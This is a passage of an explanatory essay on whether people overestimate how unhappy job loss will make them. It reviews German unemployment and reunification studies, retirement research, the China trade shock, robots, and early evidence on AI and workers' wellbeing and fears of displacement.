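The forecasting error for unemployment stayed similar in size, and statistically significant, when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people who had given both a forecast and an outcome, and when they used a comparison group of similar people who had kept their jobs. People who had been unemployed before made somewhat smaller errors, which is a tentative sign of learning. If AI displaces the same workers several times, their later forecasts might be more accurate than their first.

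### East Germans after the Wall fell

A layoff changes one household, but forecasts about AI often concern a transformation of the whole society. There are very few data on how well people predict their feelings about such a transformation. German reunification in 1990 is an exception. Hardly anyone had expected it, and the survey began asking East Germans for five-year forecasts in 1991.

Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields followed 2,725 people in *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?* (2003), an early version of an article published in 2009.

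| Year of forecast | Predicted satisfaction | Actual satisfaction five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.31 | 6.38 | 0.93 |
| 1992 | 6.97 | 6.33 | 0.64 |
| 1993 | 6.74 | 6.41 | 0.33 |
| 1994 | 6.58 | 6.55 | 0.03 |

East Germans correctly expected their lives to improve after 1991, but greatly overestimated how much. In 1991, West Germans also overestimated their future satisfaction, but by only 0.29 points. East Germans who moved west overshot by 1.35 points more than otherwise similar people who stayed. Those living near the border overshot by an extra 0.29 points, so the people closest to West German prosperity seem to have expected the most from it.

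The error disappeared within three years, mostly because people lowered their expectations. Between 1991 and 1994 the average forecast fell by 0.73 points, while the outcome rose by only 0.17. Frijters, de New and Shields (2002) concluded in a still earlier version of the study, *Individual Rationality and Learning*, that expectations were close to rational once conditions had settled, but are unlikely to be so "in times of great transition or volatility".

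East Germans' excessive optimism may not have been impact bias. Schwandt blames it on Chancellor Helmut Kohl's promise of "blooming landscapes". Economic disruption came first. *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany* (2008) reports that satisfaction dropped noticeably at unification and returned to about its 1990 level only by the late 1990s.

 

If the prosperity they imagined didn't arrive, we can't tell whether it would have made them as happy as they expected. Frijters and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by the whole population looks the same in their data as a shock nobody could have anticipated.

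People who hear Elon Musk promise an age of abundance may be in a similar position to East Germans who heard Kohl's promises. Such promises call for caution because, according to Schwandt, disappointed expectations may themselves lower life satisfaction. A model built on that idea reproduces the midlife dip in Germans' satisfaction, although other models might fit as well.

In the East German data, by 1994, people with jobs were overestimating their future satisfaction by about half a point more than unemployed people were. Frijters and colleagues suggest that the unemployed were too pessimistic because they made their forecasts in a recession and were predicting their satisfaction in 1999, which turned out to be a boom year for East Germany. If so, they misjudged the economy rather than their own feelings.

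### If the jobs don't come back

All the unemployed Germans made their forecasts after losing their jobs, when they already knew how bad the first months were. Someone who answers a poll about AI today has to guess how bad those months would be, and may exaggerate. They may also exaggerate their risk of losing their job. Balleer and colleagues found that German workers overestimated their chance of leaving or losing their job within two years by about 6 percentage points, or 45%. The unemployed Germans' forecasts also don't cover daily feelings, which may recover differently from life satisfaction.

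The largest obstacle to applying the results to AI is that they come from one country between 1991 and the mid-2000s, when most people who lost a job could eventually find another. In the invented example, people forecast an effect of −0.38 and were too pessimistic, because 90% of them found work. Suppose they make the same forecast about AI, but only 40% find work. The average effect after five years is then

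$$0.4 \times (-0.1) + 0.6 \times (-0.8) = -0.52,$$

and the same forecast is too optimistic by 0.14 points, even though unemployment and re-employment feel exactly as they did before.

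## Do people get over losing a job?

Most people who lose a job get over it, largely by finding another one. People who stay out of work remain less satisfied with their lives for years, although their days may be about as pleasant as anyone else's. So a forecast of lasting harm can be right about the life satisfaction of people who never work again, but wrong about people who find new jobs and about the daily mood of either group.

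### Five years without work

The people in Odermatt and Stutzer's study who stayed unemployed for five years showed no sign of adapting, but there were few of them. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, studied the same question using the West German part of the same survey, from 1984 to 2003. They followed 1,087 men and 1,019 women from before they became unemployed and compared each person's life satisfaction with their own ratings at other times. The figures below include people only while they are still unemployed, so that the boost from finding a job isn't mistaken for adaptation.

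| Time unemployed | Effect on men | Interviews | Effect on women | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | 1,089 | −0.53 | 1,017 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | 337 | −0.34 | 333 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | 164 | −0.34 | 138 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | 78 | −0.49 | 72 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | 39 | −0.34 | 27 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | 70 | −0.15 | 33 |

The effects are in points on the 0 to 10 scale, relative to being outside the labour force, for example as a student. Men with jobs were 0.23 points above that level, so the gap between working and being newly unemployed was about one point for men. For women it was about half a point.

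Men were no more satisfied in their fifth year of unemployment than in their first. After that, the drop in satisfaction looks smaller, but with only 70 interviews the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. Women may have adapted somewhat after four years, though there is even less evidence for that. Some of these people could have had short jobs between interviews, so Clark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only unbroken spells of unemployment and found the same pattern.

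People in the same survey adapted to worse shocks. Widowhood lowered life satisfaction by one point in the first year, but widows were back to normal by the third. Perhaps unemployment is different because it keeps producing bad news. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people adapt to an event by explaining it and then thinking about it less. If they are right, a jobseeker who receives another rejection every week has little chance to adapt.

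The same four researchers had already published a study of more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues found that people reacted strongly to unemployment and then moved back towards their earlier life satisfaction, but on average did not reach it, even after they had found work. A new spell of unemployment was no less painful for people who had been unemployed before. As we saw, people with earlier spells made slightly better forecasts, so they may learn from experience what unemployment will feel like without finding it easier to bear.

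Yearly surveys could miss an adjustment in the first few weeks. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, checked for one with monthly questionnaires on a smartphone app. They recruited employed Germans who had registered as jobseekers because they expected to lose their jobs. Among those whose employers were closing or making mass layoffs, 95 became unemployed between the first and second questionnaires, while 166 stayed in work. Life satisfaction fell among those who became unemployed, compared with those who stayed in work, and did not recover over the following months.

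### How many people suffer?

The meta-analysis *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. The average effect size was 0.51 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical unemployed person is more distressed than about seven in ten people with jobs.

Distressed people are also more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones, but Paul and Moser found that these effects were weak. The studies that followed people over time and the studies of events such as factory closures supported the view that unemployment causes distress.

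They also found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. The rate is about twice as high among the unemployed, but two-thirds of them don't have such problems. Someone who reads only the effect size could easily think that all unemployed people are miserable.

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined studies that followed a total of 65,911 people through major events. Lawes and colleagues report that unemployment lowered people's evaluations of their lives by 0.43 standard deviations in these studies. The average effect on feelings was not reliably different, but individual studies ranged from a large fall (−1.09) to a substantial improvement (0.66).

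An average can also hide how many people recover. Live Science's *Unemployment Has Little Long-Term Effect on Mental Health* describes an analysis, led by Isaac Galatzer-Levy, in which the vast majority of people eventually became as satisfied with life as they had been before losing their jobs. This is compatible with a lasting average loss. Suppose 80 people out of 100 recover completely and the other 20 remain a full point below their old level. The average loss is then

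$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2,$$

which is close to the 0.16 points that Odermatt and Stutzer found after five years. In that case, "most people get over it" and "job loss does lasting damage" would both be true, and a forecast for a typical worker would differ from a forecast for the whole group.

It is unclear whether people become more distressed the longer they are unemployed. Long-term unemployed people have worse mental health than those who have just lost a job, but this may be because people with poor mental health take longer to find work. According to *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment*, many studies that followed people over time found that their mental health worsened only slightly while they remained unemployed.

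### Dissatisfied with life, but having a good day

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction much more consistently than it worsens daily feelings. In *Dissatisfied with life, but having a good day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) asked employed and unemployed people to divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or watching television, and rate how they had felt during each. The unemployed felt sadder than the employed during similar activities. But they could use the time others spent at work for more enjoyable activities, and the two groups felt about the same over the whole day.

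An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Both people are awake for 16 hours. The employed one works for eight of them, at a happiness of 5 out of 10, and spends the rest at 7. The unemployed one is a point less happy during the same free-time activities, at 6, but does them all day:

$$\frac{8 \times 5 + 8 \times 7}{16} = 6, \qquad \frac{16 \times 6}{16} = 6.$$

The evidence is less consistent for the first half of this explanation than for the second. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021) found no clear sign in a British survey from 2014 and 2015 that unemployed people felt worse than employed people during the same kinds of activities. A 2019 version of the paper had found that they enjoyed most activities less, so the result seems to depend on the details of the analysis. Both versions found that working is one of the least enjoyable parts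 of the day and that unemployed people spend more time on pleasanter activities.

Other studies of this type, which Lawes and colleagues review, have mixed results. In one, unemployed people were sadder and more often in pain than people with jobs, but about as happy and as stressed. In others, they enjoyed their days more than people with jobs did. Researchers who ask people to look back over several weeks tend to find small increases in sadness after a job loss. Memory could explain part of the difference. Someone summing up a month may think of the job they lost, while someone describing breakfast probably won't.

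Most of these studies compare different people, so they can't show how anyone's feelings changed. Lawes and colleagues followed the same people and sent them six short questionnaires at random times on one day each month. They found no immediate effect of becoming unemployed on mood or sense of purpose. This is some evidence against the "identity crisis" that Hills predicts, but it covers only the first months. The participants had also known for weeks that they might lose their jobs, so either could have fallen before the first questionnaire. Only about 1% of the people invited ended up in the study.

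Knabe and colleagues suggest that people get used to the daily routine of unemployment but don't lower the aspirations by which they judge their lives. That would explain why life satisfaction can stay low for years even though people feel fine day to day.

Ana, the translator, is probably right if she expects to rate her life lower for as long as she is out of work. But if she expects to be miserable from morning to night, her forecast will probably be wrong from the first week, so adaptation explains little of the error. Her days may be pleasant but less meaningful, because, as Lawes and colleagues note, people find their time at work more meaningful than much else they do, even when they don't enjoy it.

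### Does unemployment leave a scar?

Researchers disagree about whether people fully recover once they have found work again. Chan and colleagues describe the two most recent studies. Rauf (2021) used updated methods on American data and found no lasting drop in satisfaction. Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring (2023) applied the same methods to German data and found that people were still less satisfied at least five years after returning to work. Since the methods were the same, the results probably differ because of the countries or the surveys, but nobody has shown which.

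Any scar is probably small on average. Odermatt and Stutzer's figure of 0.16 points after five years includes the few people who were still unemployed, who were much further below their old level. Chan and colleagues say scarring may be worse for people who were unemployed when they were young.

Clark and colleagues found that layoffs themselves had no lasting effect. Men were 0.25 points less satisfied in the year after a dismissal or plant closure and 0.20 points less in the next, but after that the effect was close to zero. For women, the effect was gone by the second year. These estimates adjust for whether people currently have a job, and some of the laid-off workers presumably went straight into a new one. So any lasting harm may come from the time spent unemployed rather than from the layoff.

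The size of a scar also depends on what researchers count as normal. Men were already 0.27 points below their usual satisfaction in the year before they became unemployed. For example, a man's satisfaction might usually be 7.0, drop to 6.7 in his last year at work, and settle at 6.8 in his new job. That is a scar of 0.2 points compared with his usual rating, but a gain of 0.1 compared with his last year at work.

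Some apparent scarring could be justified worry. Lawes and colleagues cite a study in which unemployed people with good job prospects were more satisfied than employed people who thought they would probably lose their jobs. The Germans who had lost a job five years earlier also remained pessimistic about their future. If Ana retrains as a paralegal and then watches AI improve at legal work, she may stay dissatisfied because she expects to lose that job too. By the definitions used here, her dissatisfaction would be a response to her present circumstances, not an after-effect of the first loss.

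### Deaths after a plant closure

Surveys of life satisfaction leave out people who have died. Browning and Heinesen (2012) studied Danish workers who had lost their jobs in plant closures. According to Chan and colleagues, these workers' mortality was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. The closures also increased suicides and suicide attempts, as well as deaths and hospital admissions from traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness.

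These are relative increases in what is usually a small risk. If 3 in every 1,000 workers would normally die in a year, a 79% increase means about 5.4 deaths, or 2.4 more than usual. Nearly all displaced workers would still survive the year, so a forecast that losing a job will kill a particular worker would almost always be wrong. But a policy that displaced a million such workers at once would cause about 2,400 extra deaths in the first year.

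The Danish result is a strong reason not to conclude that the harm is over once average satisfaction recovers. People could overestimate how long they will be unhappy while underestimating the danger to their health. The effect might be larger in countries with less generous welfare states than Denmark's. But the figures come from one country, and the workers in the study lost their jobs decades ago.

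### Why retirement is different

Retired people don't have jobs either, but in the American surveys that Chan and colleagues review, over 90% say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that about 70% felt much the same as before, about 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved. No group it identified got permanently worse, but the study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

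Choice seems to account for part of the difference. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they were forced out of work, for example by illness or a layoff. Their physical and mental wellbeing is worse than that of people who chose to retire, even when researchers control for health and income. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who wanted to be at home but worked for the money. But people who expect to enjoy retirement are more likely to choose it, so these comparisons may exaggerate the effect of choice itself.

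Unemployed people who reach pension age provide a better test, because the same people go from being unemployed to being retired. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that Germans who made this switch became significantly more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age.

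Chan and colleagues attribute the improvement to social norms. People expect a 60-year-old jobseeker to be working, but don't expect it of a pensioner. Norms would also help explain why unemployment hurts men more than women, and why it hurts more in countries where people feel a stronger duty to work. But retirement may also help because people can stop applying for jobs, and because a pension is usually more secure than unemployment benefit, even if it pays the same each month.

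Whatever the reason, these people had not adapted to unemployment before they reached pension age. Their satisfaction rose when their status changed, which suggests that years without a job don't have to feel bad. Forecasts about AI are also harder to judge because we don't know how society will come to see people without jobs. Someone who pictures an economy with little paid work as mass unemployment will be too gloomy if society treats it as early retirement, while someone who pictures it as a long retirement will be too hopeful if people are still embarrassed about not having a job.

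Retirement can also harm people in ways they may not notice. Several studies based on differences in pension rules have found that retiring early impairs memory and other cognitive abilities. A happy retiree might not report any problem in a wellbeing survey.

### When the neighbours are out of work too

Unemployed people seem to suffer less where many others are out of work. This is surprising because jobs are harder to find in such places, which ought to make people feel worse. In a British study that Chan and colleagues summarise, unemployed people also suffered less if their partner was unemployed.

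Widespread joblessness can also make things worse. People who still have jobs can become less happy when unemployment around them rises, perhaps because they fear for their own jobs or stay in ones they would otherwise leave. Job loss also raises mortality more where local unemployment is high, so an unemployed person in such a region may feel less shame but be more likely to die. If AI eliminated jobs across a whole economy, life satisfaction might fall less than today's figures imply, while physical health might suffer more.

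The studies also compare regions where most adults still work, so nobody can tell from them whether the stigma would fade gradually as the jobless share rose to 50% or persist until some tipping point.

The generosity of unemployment benefits might also matter, but the results of the two large meta-analyses conflict. Paul and Moser found that unemployment harmed mental health more in countries with weak protection for the unemployed, high inequality or less developed economies. An earlier review of 104 studies, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), found that neither the level of benefits nor the unemployment rate made a difference.

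### Is it the money or the work?

In the early 1980s, Marie Jahoda put forward one of psychologists' two main explanations for why unemployment hurts. She argued that people take jobs to earn a living but also get five other things from them without intending to: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in some collective purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. She thought losing these "latent" benefits was the main cause of distress.

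David Fryer replied in 1986 that the main cause was the loss of income. In his account, people are agents who make plans and try to shape their own future. Poverty and insecurity prevent this, and the resulting loss of control makes them unhappy.

According to Chan and colleagues, Creed and Macintyre (2001) compared the two theories among unemployed Australians. Financial strain best predicted how people felt, which favours Fryer's theory. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so unhappiness may have made them feel their money troubles more keenly or find it harder to organise their days.

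Some of the evidence that seems to favour Jahoda's explanation also fits Fryer's. The earlier estimate that most of the harm is unrelated to lost money comes from comparing people with the same current income. But Fryer's explanation is about insecurity as much as current income, and a laid-off worker with a good redundancy payment can still worry about next year's income. The money worries in Powdthavee's British data fit this explanation. The evidence from pensioners fits both, because retirement restored their standing, as Jahoda's theory would require, but may also have made their income more secure.

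Hills's forecast depends on Jahoda being mostly right. If Fryer is mostly right instead, a secure and generous income would remove most of the harm of losing a job. Today's unemployed rarely have such an income, so they would be a poor guide to how people displaced by AI would fare in a rich and generous society. Retirees come closer to the situation Hills assumes, with a secure income and no job, and most of them are content. But they have usually had a career already, and nobody expects them to work. A 30-year-old with the same income would have neither advantage, so Hills's forecast is most plausible for young people in a society that still expects them to have jobs.

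## What did earlier automation and trade shocks do to wellbeing, and what has AI done so far?

Competition from Chinese factories harmed American manufacturing regions until at least 2019, nearly ten years after the growth in imports levelled off. AI seems to have had much smaller effects on workers' wellbeing so far, and studies disagree about whether those effects are good or bad. But the studies cover only the first few years, and economists expected little harm from Chinese imports at first.

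Most research on trade shocks measures jobs, marriages and deaths rather than how people feel, so it mainly describes circumstances. It is still relevant to forecasts of lasting misery, because bad circumstances in a place can last longer than any one person takes to recover.

### Chinese imports and American jobs

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) studied how this affected American "commuting zones", groups of counties that share a labour market. They compared zones that specialised in goods China had begun to export, such as furniture, with zones that didn't.

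Between 2000 and 2019, import competition reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, over half of the total decline. Other local employers took on few of these workers, so the overall employment rate fell by about 1.3 points, 86% as much as the manufacturing rate. Import competition stopped growing around 2010, but the gap between the harder-hit areas and the rest remained in 2019. Areas with few graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst.

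Only immigrants and people aged 25 to 39 left the affected zones in noticeable numbers, although economists had expected unemployed workers to move to places with more jobs. Government payments rose a little but replaced only a small part of the lost income.

The decline of American coal mining followed a similar pattern. It began around 1980, and employment rates in coal regions were still low more than 25 years later.

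These are differences between regions, so they don't measure how the whole country fared. If employment falls by 3% in furniture towns and 1% elsewhere, the comparison shows a 2% effect, whether or not imports caused the 1% fall. Americans everywhere also got cheaper goods, but Autor and colleagues conclude that average real incomes probably still fell in many of the affected zones.

### Marriages, children and deaths

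Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, looked at family life and deaths in 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2014. Americans might have bought more Chinese furniture, for example, because local furniture makers were already failing, so the researchers used only the part of the rise in imports that they could predict from China's exports to eight other rich countries.

The table shows the effect of a typical decade's rise in import competition. The comparison levels are for 1990, except the level for deaths, which is an average for 1990 to 2015.

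| Outcome | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | 53.1% | −0.95 points |
| Yearly births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | 86.9 | −1.5 |
| Children living in poverty | 18.0% | +0.61 points |
| Children living with a single parent and no other partner | 16.8% | +0.30 points |
| Extra deaths among men aged 20–39, compared with women, per 100,000 over ten years | 936 | +64 |

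The extra deaths came mainly from drug and alcohol poisoning and from HIV, which people can catch by sharing needles. Homicides may also have increased, but there was no clear change in suicides.

The effect on marriage depended on whose jobs disappeared. Fewer women married when imports competed with industries that mostly employed men, and more married when those industries mostly employed women. Autor and colleagues think a man's earnings make him more attractive as a husband, and that a woman gains less from marrying when she earns more herself. So if AI mainly replaced women in offices, marriage rates might rise. But a woman who marries because her career has collapsed isn't necessarily happier, so marriage rates are a poor measure of wellbeing.

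*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2020) compares counties that a change in tariff law affected a lot with counties it affected little, before and after the change. Until 2000, Congress had to renew low tariffs on Chinese goods every year, which made American companies wary of relying on Chinese suppliers. Congress then removed the threat of a sudden tariff increase.

*Numbing the China shock* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that moving a county from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to the shock would add 2 to 3 overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year. That is a large increase relative to the average county's rate of 5 per 100,000 in 2000. The increase appeared only among people of working age, which suggests that job losses caused it.

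In an earlier draft, Pierce and Schott (2016) also reported more suicides and fewer fatal heart attacks in the affected counties. The abstract of the final version mentions only overdoses, and *When Work Disappears* found no clear effect on suicide. The evidence is therefore stronger for overdoses than for despair in general.

The shock also coincided with the opioid epidemic, and Schott told the AEA that researchers don't know why the effect was so severe. Laid-off workers may have got painkillers through disability programmes or started dealing drugs. We therefore shouldn't expect the same number of deaths if AI displaces accountants in a country where opioids are hard to get.

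### Why a place can suffer for longer than its people

Losing a factory can lead to further losses for a town. House prices and tax revenue fell more in regions with more import competition. A town with less tax revenue has less to spend on schools and parks, which makes it less attractive to new employers and to people who could leave. Young adults also have fewer potential partners with steady incomes, and more children grow up poor. Laid-off workers may get used to a new routine, but that doesn't reverse these losses.

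A place can also stay below its old level of wellbeing simply because the layoffs continue. Imagine a town where 2 in every 100 residents lose their job each year. Each of them loses 1 point of life satisfaction, then regains 0.2 points a year and has fully recovered after five years. Once this has gone on for a few years, the town's average loss is

$$0.02 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.06.$$

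The town's average stays 0.06 points down for as long as the layoffs continue, even though each person who loses a job recovers within five years. Someone looking only at the average might conclude that people never get over losing a job. AI could cause a similar series of layoffs if it becomes able to do one occupation after another.

In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual American workers through government records from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the places hit by the trade shock more than regained the jobs they had lost. But the new jobs mostly went to people who had been too young to work when the shock began, and to immigrants taking their first job in the United States. Many of these jobs were in fairly low-paid services such as shops, hotels, schools and healthcare.

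Former factory workers rarely moved into the new jobs. On average, they did not fully regain their lost earnings, and they became less likely to move away. Autor and colleagues describe them as ageing in place while the community changed around them. The number of jobs recovered, but the share of residents with a job did not, partly because so few people left.

So we can't infer how long an individual felt bad from where they lived or how many jobs there were. A 22-year-old who starts work in a hospital in 2015 has no factory job loss to adapt to, though she may earn less than her father did at her age. A former machinist may have been content for years in a town classed as depressed, or miserable in one classed as recovering.

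### Robots in factories

Robots resemble AI more closely than imports do, because the work stays in the country and a machine does it. Economists have found that robots also reduced employment and earnings in American manufacturing regions. But robots do some of the most dangerous work, so the people who keep their jobs can benefit.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found that American regions that installed more robots had fewer workplace injuries but more deaths related to drugs and alcohol. In German data that followed the same workers over time, robots made jobs less physically demanding and had no clear effect on life satisfaction. American workers who lost their jobs had a weaker safety net, which might explain part of the difference. German companies also export many robots, so fewer workers there may have lost their jobs to automation.

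Results from China conflict. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found slightly worse physical and mental health among manufacturing workers in regions with more robots, and mixed results for other workers. But Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, found better mental health among workers in cities whose industries had adopted more AI, which they attribute partly to changes in pay and in how hard people worked. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers*, a 2018 survey, also linked AI to better mental health, especially among low-skilled workers and those born before 1980, and attributed this partly to a better working environment.

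That survey compared people at a single point in time, and a company that can afford AI may treat its workers better anyway. The respondents were also people who still worked in manufacturing. If a factory replaces half its staff and gives the rest safer jobs, a survey of the remaining workers will show an improvement.

### What earlier forecasters got wrong

In the 1990s and 2000s, economists mostly expected trade with low-wage countries to do modest, widely spread harm. They thought that if a furniture factory closed in North Carolina, its workers would look for jobs in other industries and cities, so unskilled workers everywhere would lose a little. In fact, most of the workers stayed where they were and bore the losses themselves. According to a 2021 study by Autor and colleagues, standard trade models still produce only a quarter of the regional income differences seen in the data.

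This mistake about circumstances, rather than feelings, made the forecasts too optimistic. The studies of trade shocks didn't record what factory workers expected to feel, so they can't reveal impact bias either.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted people's feelings as well as economic changes. He expected living standards in the leading economies to rise four to eight times in a hundred years, and thought people might then work only fifteen hours a week. He did not expect them to enjoy the extra leisure at first, and wrote that no country could "look forward to the age of leisure and of abundance without a dread". He thought most people would still need some work to be content "for many ages to come".

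Keynes was roughly right about incomes, but most full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice as long as he expected. Because mass leisure never arrived, his forecast that people would cope badly with it remains mostly untested, and we can't say whether he exaggerated. Retired people are only a partial exception, for the reasons given earlier.

Americans worried about automation again in the early 1960s. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. It warned that automated machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with hardly any workers, and called for a guaranteed income. Unemployment fell from nearly 7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969.

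The mass unemployment predicted in the 1960s never came, and people sometimes cite this to argue that fears about AI are overblown. It is some reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment from AI, though AI can do many things that the machines of 1964 couldn't. But it isn't evidence that unemployment would hurt less than people fear, because the predicted unemployment didn't happen.

### AI and workers' wellbeing

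The best-known study that follows workers over time, by Giuntella, König and Stella, uses the same German panel as the research on job loss. They compared people in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with people in other occupations. In their 2023 draft, as summarized by the German research institute IZA, the exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives. In the version published in 2025, they found little sign of harm to wellbeing or mental health, and the exposed workers' physical health had slightly improved. But they still found a small loss of life satisfaction when they used workers' own reports of their exposure to AI.

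The result is not strong, because it changes with the definition of exposure. The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so they cover an earlier kind of AI. If the health benefits came from lighter physical work, there is little reason to expect translators to benefit in the same way.

Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, surveyed 5,742 employees in Finland in 2023 about their actual use of AI. Only 9% used it in their own work. On a five-point scale, these users were 0.13 points more satisfied with their jobs than people in workplaces without AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences such as occupation, education and health, the gap shrank to 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the apparent benefit arose because people with good jobs were more likely to use AI.

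The users did remain somewhat more enthusiastic and energetic at work, particularly the few who called AI essential to their job. In another study of Finland, *AI and Stress*, Dang and Huynh (2026) matched people who used AI at work with similar people who didn't. Users were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress, an increase of about a quarter over the usual rate. The two results are compatible, since a demanding job can be both stressful and absorbing.

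Two other surveys found opposite relationships between AI and life satisfaction. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, which uses American data from 2026, people who used AI for more tasks were more satisfied with their lives. A typical difference in use was associated with a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations in satisfaction. If answers on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.2 points, a quarter of the drop in life satisfaction among Germans in the first year after becoming unemployed. But in *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of over 8,000 employees in the European Union, those with more exposure to AI were slightly less satisfied with their lives and felt less financially secure.

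The American survey counted the tasks for which people used AI, while the European one also included software that allocates work to employees or tracks them. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has a different experience from someone whose employer uses software to time their breaks. Both surveys also compare different people rather than following the same people over time, and satisfied employees might be more willing to try new tools.

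All of this research covers people who are still employed, so it doesn't show how people feel after losing a job to AI. It also provides little evidence about adaptation. If AI makes work more interesting in the first year, the effect could fade as people get used to the tool, or grow as they find better uses for it. Researchers could find out by surveying the same employees every few months, starting before their company adopts AI.

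### Young people looking for work

Evidence that AI has reduced employment is strongest for young workers, but it is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of other workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no visible fall in total employment. In Canada, according to a November report by Head Topics on a Statistics Canada study, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else may be the cause.

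If AI is responsible, the harm might last longer than that of a mid-career layoff, because scarring may be worse among the young, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Many graduates who can't find a first job also won't appear in studies of layoffs, because they had no job to lose. Their experience is closer to that of young people in a town whose factory has closed.

### Worrying about a job you still have

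Dolan and Powdthavee's British data suggested that the fear of losing a job may make people less happy even if they never lose it. AI could cause this worry in far more people than it puts out of work.

Many Americans think AI threatens their job. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers in March 2026 how likely they were to lose their job to AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among others. Users who spent more hours with it each week worried more, even compared with people in similar occupations. Those who used it for programming or mathematics also worried more than those who used it for writing.

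Hartley and colleagues then checked whether exposed occupations had lost jobs since ChatGPT came out, and found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs. Their conclusion that the fears "are not borne out" is premature. Workers were predicting what would happen by March 2028, but the layoff data end in November 2025 and the advertisement data in February 2025. The researchers acknowledge that the workers could be correctly forecasting losses that haven't happened yet.

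The margin of error also includes real losses. The best estimate is that job advertisements fall by 2.7% when the share of an occupation's workers using AI rises by 10 percentage points, but the fall could be as large as 8%. With a different measure of exposure, the estimated fall was 11% and statistically significant. Hartley and colleagues distrust that measure because it depends on how much people actually use AI, and companies already short of money may adopt AI the fastest.

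American workers also don't exaggerate every risk to their jobs. In 2024, they put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13%, slightly below the 16% who typically lose theirs in a year.

The best evidence here on how such fears affect wellbeing comes from Finland, where Bryson and colleagues found that employees who thought technology might soon replace their work were less satisfied with their jobs than others, whether or not their workplace used AI. The share who thought so was 7.9% in 2018 and 7.8% in 2023, so employees were not yet more fearful after ChatGPT arrived. The fear was more common among employees who used AI themselves (15.5%) than among those whose workplace had none (5.4%).

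Bryson and colleagues used employment records to follow their 2018 survey respondents for another five years. Those who had feared replacement were no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or become unemployed, except for a difference in unemployment in 2020, during the pandemic. The fear was associated with lower satisfaction, although most people who had it did not experience the loss they feared.

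This doesn't prove that fear of AI makes people unhappy. Someone who already dislikes their job, or has a gloomy temperament, may be quicker to believe that a machine will replace them. Job satisfaction is also only part of life satisfaction. A better study would start before people began to worry and follow them as their fears rose or fell.

If the worry does cause harm, exaggerated forecasts of misery cause some misery themselves. The worry would also make the effect of displacement harder to measure. Suppose worry about AI has lowered the life satisfaction of everyone in an occupation from 7.0 to 6.7. Some of them then lose their jobs and fall to 6.0, while the rest stay at 6.7. Comparing people who lost their jobs with people who kept them, as recommended earlier, would show a loss of 0.7 points. But AI has lowered the displaced workers' satisfaction by a full point, including the 0.3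 points everyone lost to worry, so a worker who had correctly predicted a loss of 1 point would seem to have exaggerated.

### How early is it?

Job losses from AI may be less concentrated in particular towns than those from Chinese imports were. American workers with graduate degrees were more than twice as likely to use AI at work in late 2024 as those without a college degree, and regions with many graduates coped better with the China shock. If job losses are spread across large cities with varied economies, displaced workers may find other work nearby more easily. But if AI does the same office work everywhere, workers will have no unaffected region to move to, and other local industries may be cutting staff too.

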